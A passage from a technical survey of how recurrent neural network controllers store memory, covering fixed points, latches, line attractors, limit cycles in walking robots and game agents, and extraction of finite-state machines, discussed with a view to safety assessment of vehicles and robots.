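Above that value both points disappear, and the state moves to the remaining, upper point. When the input stops, the unit stays there. Only an input below about −0.21 can bring it back, and that input too has to last long enough.

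A small difference in the length of an input pulse can determine which value the unit holds afterward. With an input of 0.3, the state climbs from −0.859 to −0.16 in eight steps. If the input ends there, the state falls back to −0.859. One more step of input, which lasts 0.02 seconds at 50 updates a second, takes the state to +0.07, and it then rises to +0.859 and stays there.

The car that passes the parked van could use such a latch to remember the pedestrian. Unlike a memory that slowly fades, the latch would not be changed by weak, brief disturbances. But a reflection lasting nine steps would also set it, and unless training had produced a reliable signal to clear it, the car would keep braking on an empty road. A latch that stored "the road is clear" would be more dangerous. Test drives that always start with a reset hidden state might miss both faults, because they might never put the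 unit in its other state.

The eigenvalues alone would not reveal the latching either. At the latched points the memory time is only 1.1 steps, shorter than for the unit with $w = 0.5$. This describes how fast the unit recovers from a small disturbance, but the unit can stay at either of the two points indefinitely. Anyone who quotes a memory time for a controller should therefore also report how many stable points the search found, and for which inputs.

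### Storing a quantity along a line

A latch stores a yes or a no, but to store a quantity, such as how strongly the evidence favors one option, a network needs a continuous line of fixed points, called a line attractor. If the state is pushed off the line, it returns quickly, while its position along the line barely changes.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* found approximate line attractors in networks that classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The study covers LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and one other gated design, each trained on three collections of reviews. For an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, a search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve aligned with the output weights. Words such as "amazing" moved the state one way along the curve, words such as "horrible" moved it the other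 way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

The slowest memory along this line lasted about 1,000 words, and the next two lasted about 100 each. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the formula above, the slowest memory would still hold 84% of the first word's effect at the end of such a review, and the other two would each hold about 17%.

In effect, the network counts good and bad words. The accuracy results fit this account, since a simple classifier that ignores word order came close to the LSTM on Yelp reviews (93.4% against 95.1%) and beat all four networks on IMDB film reviews. The linear approximation had an error of around 10% over a single step, but the errors accumulated over many steps until the approximate trajectory diverged from the real one, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A controller takes thousands of steps in a minute or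 two, so an assessor could not simulate one linear model in its place.

Word counting cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) confirmed that order matters by shuffling the words of the test reviews, which lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4%, roughly to the level of a word counter. They then looked for words that change how the network responds to the next word. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they put the network on the line attractor, fed it that word and measured the change in the Jacobian with respect to the input.

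Words such as "not", "never" and "extremely" push the state off the line, and it takes 5 to 10 steps to return. During that time, they change the effect of the words that follow. After "not", a good word counts for less and a bad word raises the prediction. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added these effects to a word-counting model and recovered more than 90% of the GRU's advantage over it.

The usual plots of the hidden state don't show these excursions. Analysts often plot only the first two principal components, the directions in which the recorded states vary most, and the movements caused by "not" lie outside them. Researchers found these movements only by measuring how the network's response to inputs changed. A direction with little variation can still determine how a network reacts. In a controller, a small shift missing from such a plot could reverse the response to the next obstacle.

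### How much the solutions have in common

If every recurrent network solved a given task in the same way, engineers could learn the solution once and look for it in each new controller. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues examined this with many networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025), that work suggests that the arrangement of fixed points on many tasks does not depend on whether the network is plain, a GRU or an LSTM. Even the sentiment study had an exception, though, since its plain network trained on Yelp also showed an unstable oscillation.

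A more recent case fits the idea less well. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained small networks to sort voice-assistant requests into seven intents, such as playing music or asking for the weather. They set the input to zero and searched for fixed points, starting from more than 25,000 states that the networks had visited.

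| Network | Embedding and hidden size | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 and 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain | 16 and 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 and 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 and 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The counts vary with the network's type and size. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained each configuration ten times but report one count for each, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

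All four networks have fewer stable points than intents. Their hidden states still form seven clear clusters at the end of sentences, because the network has to classify each sentence only once, at the last word. If the input then stayed at zero and the search missed no attractors, the larger GRU could settle into at most three of the seven answers. This is harmless for a voice assistant, but a controller runs continuously, and an initially correct answer that drifts into another one a few seconds later could be dangerous.

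Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also trained a GRU on requests to an airline information system, where about 74% of the examples belong to one intent. Overall accuracy was 93.7%, but the network misclassified every request about meals, having seen only six in training. Most of the rare intents were mixed together in one dense area of the state space. Requests for a flight number formed a fairly distinct group, but the output weights pointed in a different direction. These explanations rest on geometry alone, and the paper reports no ablation to confirm them. Driving data are just as imbalanced, with emergencies among the rare cases.

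### A network that never rests

Torre and colleagues trained plain networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which jump at random between a few discrete states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. The networks received only random noise as input. Their dynamics departed further from the standard picture, which would suggest a stable point for each discrete state, with noise moving the network from one to another.

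Without input, however, the activity always collapsed to a single fixed point. With noise, the state moved around a closed orbit, slowly through regions that correspond to the different outputs and quickly between them. The size of the orbit grew in proportion to the variance of the noise. Torre and colleagues conclude that linearising around the fixed point gives limited insight, because the network computes away from that point.

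The researchers examined the state space region by region, and then the connections. In a network that imitates a two-state model, six units in two groups of three start the jumps between regions, and larger groups of units accumulate the noise that triggers these jumps. Silencing the six units trapped the state in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot. Interfering with unrelated units did not stop the jumps. These interventions are stronger evidence than a picture of a trajectory because they show that changing the supposed mechanism changes the behaviour.

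Sensor data are not pure noise, so a controller does not necessarily work this way. But if one did, an engineer who analysed it on a bench with zero input would find one reassuring resting state, even though the network would hardly ever be near that state in operation.

### Changing inputs and missed points

In a moving vehicle the input never stays constant, and a change in input can remove a memory. In the one-unit latch, for example, an input of 0.21 removes one of the two memories. One remedy is to repeat the search for fixed points at many constant inputs and see where points appear or vanish. This works well if one part of the input changes rarely. Smith and colleagues trained a network to add up one of two noisy signals, while a constant third input indicated which one. They found a separate line attractor for each setting of the third input. In each, the left eigenvector picked out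 the relevant signal and gave almost no weight to the other. The same method could suit a drone that switches between cruising and landing. If the whole input changes faster than the state can settle, the state never reaches the fixed points. It is then more useful to measure how the state responds to inputs along its actual path, as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did.

Slow points can be mistaken for fixed points. If the latch is resting at its lower point and receives an input of 0.21, just above the threshold, no fixed point remains there. Yet the state takes about 80 steps to cross zero, most of them near −0.58, where it moves by less than 0.002 a step. At 50 updates a second, it looks like a stable memory for about 1.6 seconds. A numerical search therefore needs a limit on how fast a state can move and still count as a fixed point. In the sentiment study, a state counted if its units typically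 changed by less than 0.0001 per step. A state that kept drifting at that speed would move by 0.1 per unit in 1,000 steps. This makes no difference for a 175-word review, but it could matter for a robot, which would take 1,000 steps in 20 seconds at the same update rate.

The search can also miss fixed points altogether, because it explores only the surroundings of its starting guesses, which come from recorded runs. This is sensible for understanding normal operation, but a safety assessor is also interested in states that no recording contains. In *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023) calculated the number and positions of the fixed points in a standard model of a chaotic network, one in which nearby trajectories drift apart. They found that the fixed points and the trajectories occupy separate shells of the state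 space. In such a network, a linear approximation at a fixed point would describe a region that the trajectories do not enter. However, this result is about a theoretical model, and a well-trained controller may not be chaotic.

In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) aim to solve the fixed-point equations globally rather than near chosen guesses. They pick a direction and follow the curve of states that the update would move forwards or backwards along that direction. This set of states includes every fixed point, because the update moves a fixed point by zero. But the set can consist of several separate pieces, and following one does not lead to the others, so the search may miss some fixed points.

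### Switching between linear models

Two practical problems remain even with a good list of fixed points. It is often unclear which point to linearise around when the state lies between several of them, and the errors build up over time. Smith and colleagues address both by training the explanation together with the network. Alongside the recurrent network they run a second system with its own state $a$:

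$$a(t+1) - e = J(e)\,(a(t) - e) + J_{\text{in}}(e)\,(x(t) - x^*)$$

Here $e$ is the point around which the system linearises, $J_{\text{in}}$ contains the derivatives with respect to the input, and $x^*$ is a reference input, usually zero. A small additional network computes $e$ at every step from the current value of $a$. Training encourages the original network and the linear system to solve the task, their states to stay close together, and each $e$ to be nearly a fixed point of the original network.

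The result is a switching linear model that can follow the network through a whole trial, whereas the standard method has to restart from the true state at every step. Even without restarting, the switching model had a clearly smaller average error in both synthetic tasks. When Smith and colleagues used the method in a model of recordings from a monkey's motor system, a single linear system described every moment of every reach without switching.

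The drawback is that the training changes the network it is meant to explain. In the three-bit task, the stable corners and the saddles were replaced by eight points that are only marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. The same happened when training began from the weights of a trained standard GRU. An eigenvalue of 0.975 corresponds to a memory time of about 40 steps. That is ample for trials of 25 steps, but a true latch would hold its bits indefinitely and this solution might not. Smith and colleagues suggest that their training could make networks more robust, and say that larger studies are needed to find out. A manufacturer that applied it to an approved controller would have a better explanation, but of a new controller, and would have to repeat all the tests.

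Smith and colleagues expect their model to fail only when switching between linearisations around fixed points describes the dynamics poorly. The noise-driven networks of Torre and colleagues seem to be such a case, because they have several distinct modes of behaviour but only one known fixed point to linearise around.

### Exact answers in piecewise-linear networks

An analyst can find every fixed point of a network whose nonlinear function is piecewise linear. The state space of such a network divides into regions, and the update is exactly linear inside each one. The analyst solves a linear equation for each region and checks whether the solution lies inside that region. If it does, the solution is a fixed point. Otherwise, the region has none.

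Replace the $\tanh$ in the one-unit latch with a function that passes values between −1 and 1 unchanged and cuts off everything beyond. With $w = 1.5$ and a constant input $x$ there are three regions to check:

- In the lower region the state is −1, and this is a fixed point if $x \le 0.5$.
- In the middle region the equation $h = 1.5h + x$ gives $h = -2x$, which lies inside the region if $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. The eigenvalue is 1.5, so the point is unstable.
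- In the upper region the state is +1, and this is a fixed point if $x \ge -0.5$.

The list is complete, and it holds for every constant input. The latch loses its lower memory when the input exceeds exactly 0.5.

The most common piecewise-linear unit is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For a plain network of such units, with recurrent weights $W$ and all constant terms and inputs collected in a vector $b$, the equation for one region is

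$$h^* = (I - DW)^{-1} D\,b$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each silent one. If the matrix in brackets has no inverse, an eigenvalue is exactly 1, and the region may contain a whole line or plane of fixed points. Smith and colleagues mention earlier work that uses this on purpose, with a training penalty that pushes part of a piecewise-linear network towards a plane attractor so that it can learn long-term dependencies.

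A network with $N$ ReLU units has up to $2^N$ regions. The *RAPTOR* drone controller has 16 hidden units, so there are at most 65,536 small linear systems to solve, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The networks that Torre and colleagues analysed also use ReLU units, but most of their analysis concerns networks with 150 units, which have up to about $10^{45}$ regions. They found their single fixed point by simulating from random starting states, which cannot find unstable points because the state moves away from them. Another exact method is to solve the system for one region, check which region the solution falls in, and solve that region's system next. This can find many points quickly, but unlike solving every region, it does not prove that the list is complete.

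The same calculation finds repeating cycles if the analyst applies it to several updates in a row. For a cycle of two steps in a network of 16 units, the number of cases rises to about 4 billion. The stride of a walking robot takes tens of updates, so a complete search for cycles of that length is infeasible even in a network this small.

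## Hidden-state paths in working controllers

Fixed-point searches hold the network's input constant, but a walking robot's input changes at every step, partly because of the robot's own movements. The hidden state of a working controller therefore follows a path that depends on the network, the robot and the ground. Researchers have recorded such paths in simulated robots, game-playing agents and artificial insects. Some have also pushed the state off its path to see whether it returns.

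### The controller and its surroundings as one system

Let $s$ stand for everything that changes in the machine and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds. The controller receives an observation $x$ that depends on $s$, and its action $a$ depends on $x$ and $h$. The two parts evolve as

$$s(t+1) = G(s(t), a(t)), \qquad h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))$$

Neither equation can run without the other, so the thing to analyse is the joint state $(s, h)$.

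Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, work through a case small enough to solve exactly. A mass slides along a line without friction. At each step its position changes by its velocity, and its velocity changes by the force that the controller applies. The controller should bring the mass to rest at position 0, but it senses only the position $p$. Early in training, the network learns simply to push back, with $a = -kp$ for some small $k$. The eigenvalues of the mass and network together are then

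$$\lambda = 1 \pm i\sqrt{k}, \qquad |\lambda| = \sqrt{1+k}$$

The magnitude is above 1 for every positive $k$. With $k = 0.1$, the mass's swings grow about elevenfold in 50 steps. Yet this network has no memory, so on its own it is as stable as a network can be.

Storing one past value is enough to stabilize the system. Suppose a second unit holds the previous position, and the force is $-0.1\,p(t) - 0.5\,(p(t) - p(t-1))$. The difference between the two positions approximates the velocity, and the largest eigenvalue of the network and the system it controls, taken together, drops to a magnitude of 0.81. The network's own recurrent matrix still has only zero eigenvalues, so they can't be used to tell the stable controller from the unstable one.

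A network that is unstable on its own can also be stable when coupled to the system it controls. In Ger and Barak's equations, a linear network with a recurrent eigenvalue of −1.5 would diverge alone, but with suitable input and output weights, every eigenvalue of the coupled pair is 0.5 or 0. If the position sensor failed and delivered only zeros, this network's hidden state could grow without limit.

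Ger and Barak also trained two identical networks of 100 units in different ways. One practised controlling the mass, while the other learned to copy an already trained controller's outputs on random inputs, without interacting with the mass. Partway through training, the copying network became much worse at control and then recovered, though its copying error improved only slightly during the recovery. Engineers who test a driving network by replaying recorded drives and comparing its commands with a human's measure something similar to this copying error.

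### The loop in a walking robot

Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, recorded the 128 cell values of an LSTM that controls a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. As the robot walks at 2 metres per second, the cell state goes round a smooth, nearly circular loop once per stride. The motor commands trace a figure of eight with sharp turns. To put a number on the difference, they use a measure from neuroscience called tangling. With $h$ for the recorded state and $\dot h$ for its rate of change, it is

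$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\lVert \dot h(t) - \dot h(t') \rVert^2}{\lVert h(t) - h(t') \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Tangling is high when two recorded states lie close together but lead in different directions, as at the crossing of a figure of eight. A little noise there could put the state on the wrong branch. The LSTM's state was less tangled than its motor commands, and its loops for different walking speeds stayed apart from one another.

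They then suddenly changed the robot's velocity. The LSTM's state left the loop and returned within one to two strides. They take this as confirmation of a stable limit cycle, an isolated closed loop that nearby trajectories converge to. This was a single trial, so it doesn't show how far the state can move from the loop and still return.

A smooth loop also doesn't show that the robot is hard to knock over. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) looked for differences between robust and fragile controllers of the same robot. They compared three types of network: an LSTM whose training algorithm traced each error back 16 time steps, an LSTM whose training algorithm traced it back 4, and a feedforward network with no memory. They trained each type once with random pushes and once without, which gave six controllers.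 For each controller, they simulated 100 robots at every combination of 17 sideways push strengths and two durations, 20,400 trials in all.

The feedforward network did best among the controllers trained without pushes. Training with pushes helped the 4-step LSTM modestly and the 16-step LSTM a great deal, although no training push exceeded about a quarter of the robot's weight in any direction. The table compares the two LSTMs, and its recovery figures are for the versions trained with pushes.

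| | 16-step LSTM | 4-step LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Time span of training errors | 320 ms | 80 ms |
| Pushes reliably survived, in body weights | −3.5 to 3 | −2.5 to 1.5 |
| Attractors | 2 | 2 |
| Marginally stable points | 0 | 1 |
| Saddle points | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour when told to stand | balances in place | steps in place |

Rush and colleagues connect the fragile controller's extra saddle points with its restless standing. The connection is plausible because they searched for fixed points with the sensory input at zero, which is closer to standing than to walking. For the same reason, the search is weaker evidence about pushes at 2 metres per second. In the robust controller, all three fixed points lie in the middle of the walking loop, where the state does not go during normal walking.

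The bigger weakness is that the study has only one controller per condition. A second 16-step LSTM with different starting weights might have had five fixed points, or fallen over more often. The study therefore does not establish that seven fixed points are worse than three, but it suggests that an engineer could compare fixed-point counts across many controllers to see whether they predict falls.

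### Pushing the state along its path and across it

Rush and colleagues also disturbed the hidden state directly, rather than the robot's body. They added the same displacement along the first principal component at two moments in the stride. At one moment, the displacement pointed along the state's direction of travel. The state returned to its loop, but the timing of both the state and the gait stayed shifted earlier or later from then on. At the other moment, the displacement pointed across the direction of travel, and the gait barely changed. A displacement along the fourth component also had little effect.

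This is how a freely running limit cycle should behave. A state pushed sideways off the loop gets pulled back, but one pushed along the loop is still on it, so nothing corrects the shift in timing.

Engineers who study walking often remove this timing effect with a Poincaré map, which records the system once per stride, at the same point in the movement. The cycle then becomes a fixed point of the map, so the usual eigenvalue analysis applies. *Adaptive, Fast Walking in a Biped Robot under Neuronal Control and Learning* applies the idea to RunBot, a two-legged robot with a reflex-based neural controller. In a real walking test, small obstacles such as thin books disturbed RunBot's gait, which soon returned to its normal orbit. RunBot is physical hardware, unlike the simulated ANYmal, but the obstacles were less than 4% of its size and its controller is not a trained LSTM.

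A shift in timing may still matter for safety. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) found that the most robust of four new controllers recovered from a strong sideways push 98% of the time if the push came at the start of the stride, but only 5% of the time if it came 200 milliseconds later. A disturbance that only moves the robot to a different part of its stride can therefore determine whether it recovers from the next push.

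### What the memory in a walking robot is for

The hidden state circles once per stride, and this loop helps the robot walk but isn't necessary for walking. In an ablation test in the 2024 work, Rush and colleagues held every recurrent unit at its average value, which erases the memory. The robot kept walking, but slowed from 2.0 to 1.6 metres per second. Much of the loop probably reflects the movement of the legs. Two leaky units that respond at different speeds could not make anything walk, but they would also trace a loop if they received the rhythmic signals from the joint sensors.

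The result also complicates a claim in the earlier paper's abstract that continued walking with a zeroed hidden state is a sign of a fragile controller with weak recurrence. That paper reports no experiment to support the claim, and in 2024 a robust controller kept walking in a similar test, though its units were held at their averages rather than at zero.

Recovery from a push, by contrast, depended heavily on a few memory cells. The 2024 team applied a sideways force of 3.5 times body weight for 80 milliseconds, at a point in the stride where the intact controller always recovered. In each trial they also silenced a random group of units, starting with groups of eight, then sixteen, and so on. They compared the falls with the lists of silenced units and identified seven of the 128 memory cells. Silencing just those seven cut the recovery rate from 100% to 3%. When cells were chosen at random,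 the rate fell that low only after nearly all of them were silenced.

This is much stronger evidence about individual cells than the ablations in the response-characterization study gave, and it comes from a closed loop. But it covers only one push, from one side, at one moment in the stride, and a push from the other side may well depend on other cells. The team had also ranked the cells by their estimated influence on the hip joint that makes the rescuing step, but the ranking picked out only two of the seven. The other five affect recovery by a route that nobody has traced yet.

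### Cycles in mazes and video games

Li and colleagues claim more broadly that trained recurrent policies settle into limit cycles across many tasks, network types and training methods. They tested plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a state-space model. In one task, the agent had to find its way through a 10 × 10 maze while seeing only the 3 × 3 area around it. The other tasks came from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with computer-generated levels.

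In each trial, the agent plays the same maze or level several times. The agent returns to the start after each attempt, but its hidden state carries over, so it can use what it found out earlier. After a few attempts, the agent repeats one good route, and its hidden state goes round a closed loop once per attempt.

To check whether the loops are stable, Li and colleagues compute a finite-time Lyapunov indicator. They run the joint system twice from almost the same state and measure the distance $\delta$ between the two runs:

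$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \ln\frac{\delta(t+k+1)}{\delta(t+k)}$$

A negative value means the runs converge, a positive value means they drift apart exponentially, as in chaos, and a value near zero means the difference between them stays about the same. Over the $K = 1{,}000$ steps that Li and colleagues used, an indicator of −0.01 means the difference shrinks by a factor of about 22,000, and +0.01 means it would grow by the same factor.

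The paper compares trained and untrained networks in three settings: a GRU in the mazes, a GRU in the game *Jumper*, and Mamba in *Jumper*. The indicator was consistently negative for the trained networks and positive for the untrained ones. For plain networks, the paper shows loops but does not report this comparison.

The indicator has some limits as a safety measure. The intermediate distances in the sum cancel, leaving only the first and last. Two runs could therefore separate widely for a second, long enough for a crash, and still score well if they had come together by step 1,000. A negative value also doesn't show that there is a limit cycle, since a stable fixed point gives one too. A freely running gait would score close to zero, because shifts in timing never fade. Li and colleagues call convergence the defining signature of a limit cycle, but a healthy walking robot might not pass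 that test. Their agents probably pass because the maze or game fixes the timing.

The untrained networks are also a weak comparison. Whether a random network amplifies small differences depends heavily on the size of its starting weights, and with small enough weights the differences would fade there too. Comparing trained controllers that fail with trained controllers that work would be more useful.

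### How much the resets contribute

The agent starts the same route over and over, so its observations repeat. Li and colleagues prove that such repetition can produce a loop in the hidden state. If each update multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most $c < 1$, whatever the input, and the input repeats every $T$ steps, then one round multiplies the distance by at most $c^T$, and every starting state converges to the same loop of $T$ steps. For example, a leaky unit that keeps 0.9 of its old state at each step cuts any difference to 12% in a 20-step round, even if it is untrained and cannot solve a maze.

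Li and colleagues reply that a loop counts only if it can keep itself going. They recorded one round of a trained agent's observations and actions, then replayed the observations for 1,000 steps, starting the network from each of 100,000 random hidden states. Most of the states settled into stable loops, but most of those loops would have produced wrong actions, which in a real run would change what the agent sees next and break the loop. A small fraction of the loops gave exactly the right actions at every step. The team found these self-sustaining loops in trained networks but not in random ones, which shows that training adds something the resets alone do not supply.

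The wrong loops are perhaps the more important finding for a safety assessor. Those hidden states all received identical observations for 1,000 steps but still ended up in different loops with different actions. The effect of the starting state therefore does not fade everywhere, and the condition in the proof can hold only in parts of the state space. Li and colleagues checked the condition along one 50-step loop of a GRU, where the eigenvalues of the change per step, $h(t+1) - h(t)$, all had negative real parts. An eigenvalue of −3 in the update itself would pass that check, even though it would triple a disturbance at every step.

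The team also disturbed the hidden state during play. In the mazes and most of the games, the state soon returned to its loop, but in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish* it often wandered for much longer. In these two games, enemies, projectiles and fish move on their own, and the player mostly has to react to them. Traffic is more like *Bossfight* than a maze that restarts from the same square. According to the description of these tests, the stream of observations stayed otherwise unchanged. If that means the team replayed the inputs, the tests show that the hidden state recovers from a disturbance, but not that the agent and the game recover together.

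Li and colleagues used no physical robot or car, and they acknowledge that controllers in tasks without episodes may settle at fixed points or behave chaotically instead. The rhythm of a walking robot's legs can drive a cycle in its controller's hidden state, but a car on an ordinary road has no comparable rhythm, so there is little reason to expect a loop in its controller.

### Transplanting a memory

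An agent in a new maze usually needs about 250 steps to find a good route and settle on it. In their paper's strongest experiment, which does not depend on cycles, Li and colleagues gave an agent at the start the hidden state of one that had already settled. The agent that received it typically settled after about 50 steps, so the state evidently contained the route.

The team then narrowed down which part of the state contains this information. They had already found the directions in the hidden state that correlate best with the shape of the agent's route. When they kept these directions and randomised the rest, agents still needed about 50 steps. Randomising the best-correlated directions instead brought the figure back to about 250. The transplant shows that the agent uses this information, which the correlation alone could not establish because it could have been a by-product of the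 route.

An engineer could do the same with the car that passes a parked van. The engineer would copy the hidden state from a simulated drive in which a pedestrian walked behind the van into a drive where the street was empty all along, and check whether the car brakes. The engineer would then put the empty-street state into the first drive and check whether the car stops braking. If both happen, the hidden state carries the information that makes the car brake. However, a swap can create a combination of memory and surroundings that no real history would produce, so a crash after such a swap would not prove that the car is dangerous.

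### A controller that never settles

Some controllers have neither a fixed point nor a single cycle. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, trained plain networks of 64 units to steer a simulated insect towards the source of a smell. The smell arrives in separate puffs, and the wind may change direction. The agent senses only the wind and the smell at its own position, 25 times a second.

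Singh and colleagues found no fixed points in these networks. When the agent has smelled nothing for more than about a second, it usually flies in spirals or swings from side to side, and its hidden state follows something close to a limit cycle. While it is tracking the plume, the hidden state moves within a funnel-shaped region. When the agent has just lost the plume, the state passes through a shapeless transition zone between these two structures. Singh and colleagues conclude that existing fixed-point methods do not apply to structures like these.

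Before training, all the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrices lay within the unit circle; afterwards, several lay outside it. As in Ger and Barak's linear example, this does not make the agent unstable in flight, because the smell and the wind keep correcting the state, and the $\tanh$ keeps it within bounds. Most of the memory times that Singh and colleagues calculated were under half a second. Longer memory still helped when the wind shifted. Feedforward networks did better with a longer window of past observations, and the recurrent networks beat them in every condition.

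A robot that loses its target could behave in the same way. Its search cycle may be stable but still unsafe, since a drone that spirals and drifts while looking for a lost signal can hit a building. The causes of the state entering and leaving that cycle matter more here than whether the cycle is stable.

Singh and colleagues analysed the best five of their 14 trained agents, and four of the five showed this pattern. They report that performance varied notably between agents, so studying the weaker ones could have helped explain failures. They also recorded the hidden state without disturbing it, so their recordings cannot show whether the funnel pulls a displaced state back or just reflects the smell as it comes and goes.

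## Turning the hidden state into a finite-state machine

Singh and colleagues' description, with a few regions of the state space and the moves between them, is much shorter than a full record of the hidden state. A finite-state machine makes this kind of description exact. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input. In a Moore machine, each state also has a fixed output, which for a controller is an action.

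If a small finite-state machine behaves like the network, a person can read the controller's memory off a diagram. A program can also check a safety rule against input sequences of any length, including sequences that nobody has recorded.

### A controller that remembers a stop signal

Suppose the one-unit latch $h(t+1) = \tanh(1.5\,h(t) + x(t))$ controls a car's brakes, and the car brakes whenever $h$ is positive. A stop signal gives $x = 2$, a go signal gives $x = -2$, and $x$ is 0 otherwise. Call the negative hidden states Drive and the positive ones Brake. The transition table is then:

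| Current state | No signal | Stop signal | Go signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Drive | Brake | Drive |
| Brake | Brake | Brake | Drive |

This table is exact. Since $h$ lies between −1 and 1, the sum inside the $\tanh$ is always above 0.5 after a stop signal and below −0.5 after a go signal. Without a signal, $h$ keeps its sign. The table therefore holds for any sequence of these signals, and only a go signal releases the brake, however long ago the stop signal came.

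Few trained networks allow such a short proof, so researchers usually estimate the machine from the network's behaviour.

### Clustering and counting

One way to build the machine is to run the trained network on many inputs, record its hidden states and group them with a clustering algorithm. A common choice is k-means, which places $k$ centres and assigns each hidden state to the nearest one. Each cluster becomes a state of the machine. For every cluster and input, the analyst counts how often each cluster comes next and enters the most frequent one in the transition table.

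This works for the latch as long as the signals are strong. But if a branch partly covers the stop sign and reduces the input to 0.3, the latch doesn't flip until the ninth step. The recordings then contain eight moves from Drive to Drive for every move from Drive to Brake, so according to the table, the car never brakes for a faint sign, however long the sign stays in view. The Drive cluster is too coarse, because some of its states are one step from braking and others are nine. More clusters would help, but nobody knows in advance how many a network needs.

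Clustering also assumes that hidden states which lie close together mean the same thing. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, call this the clustering hypothesis. They tested it on 59 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise, so they knew the correct machine for each one. They trained 24 networks per language, covering LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of plain network in three sizes, and kept the 1,350 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Then they fed the same strings to each network and to the correct machine, and labelled each hidden state with the state the machine was in at that moment.

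They scored each cluster by its ambiguity. If a share $p_q$ of the cluster's hidden states carries the label $q$, and the correct machine has $|Q|$ states, the ambiguity is

$$-\sum_q p_q \log_{|Q|} p_q$$

It is 0 when all the hidden states in the cluster have the same label and 1 when they are spread evenly over all the labels.

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, separated the hidden states perfectly in 91% of the networks when given the labels, so the hidden states nearly always contain the information. An engineer with a real controller has no labels, and finding the information without them is harder. With eight clusters for every state of the correct machine, k-means grouped the hidden states perfectly in 58% of the networks. The average ambiguity was only 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. Mean shift, another clustering algorithm, found perfect clusters in almost every network,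 but it produced up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 hidden states, which simplifies them very little.

GRUs formed the clearest clusters, and plain networks with ReLU units formed the least clear. As networks became more accurate in training, their clusters generally became less ambiguous. Muškardin and colleagues still conclude that nobody can rely on the clustering hypothesis alone in applications such as autonomous driving. Their test also favoured the hypothesis, because every task had an exact finite-state solution and only a few input symbols.

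### Learning a machine by asking questions

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the teacher accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, returns a sequence that shows the error.

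In the stop-signal example, let "accept" mean that the car is braking at the end of the sequence. L\* first queries the empty sequence, which is rejected. It then queries each single signal, and only the stop signal is accepted, so the machine needs a second state. Next, it queries the stop signal followed by one more input. The sequence is accepted if that input is nothing or another stop signal, and rejected if it is a go signal. These answers are enough for L\* to propose the two-state table as an equivalence query.

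The algorithm answers a membership query by running the network on the sequence. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can run the network on every sequence. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second machine, which they build by dividing the network's hidden states into groups. They start with a single group and compare this machine step by step with the one L\* proposes. When the two conflict on a sequence, the network's output shows which is wrong. If the L\* machine is wrong, L\* receives the sequence as a counterexample and revises its proposal. If the grouping is wrong, the algorithm splits a group. The process stops when the machines agree or time runs out.

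Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement between the proposed machine and the network. But Weiss and colleagues point out that when the two machines agree with each other, both can still differ from the network.

The method recovered each of the Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark of seven small languages, in under two seconds. Another test used an LSTM that recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. However, the search did not produce a usable explanation, because the last state machine it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. The method may therefore be more useful to a safety assessor for finding a network's errors than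 for drawing its state diagram.

Even an exact state diagram can be too large to read. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) considers strings with $b$ kinds of bracket, nested up to $n$ deep. A finite-state machine needs on the order of $b^n$ states to recognise them, but a recurrent network needs only on the order of $n \log b$ units. With two kinds of bracket nested up to 20 deep, and ignoring constant factors, the machine needs about a million states and the network needs tens of units.

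### Probabilities in place of fixed transitions

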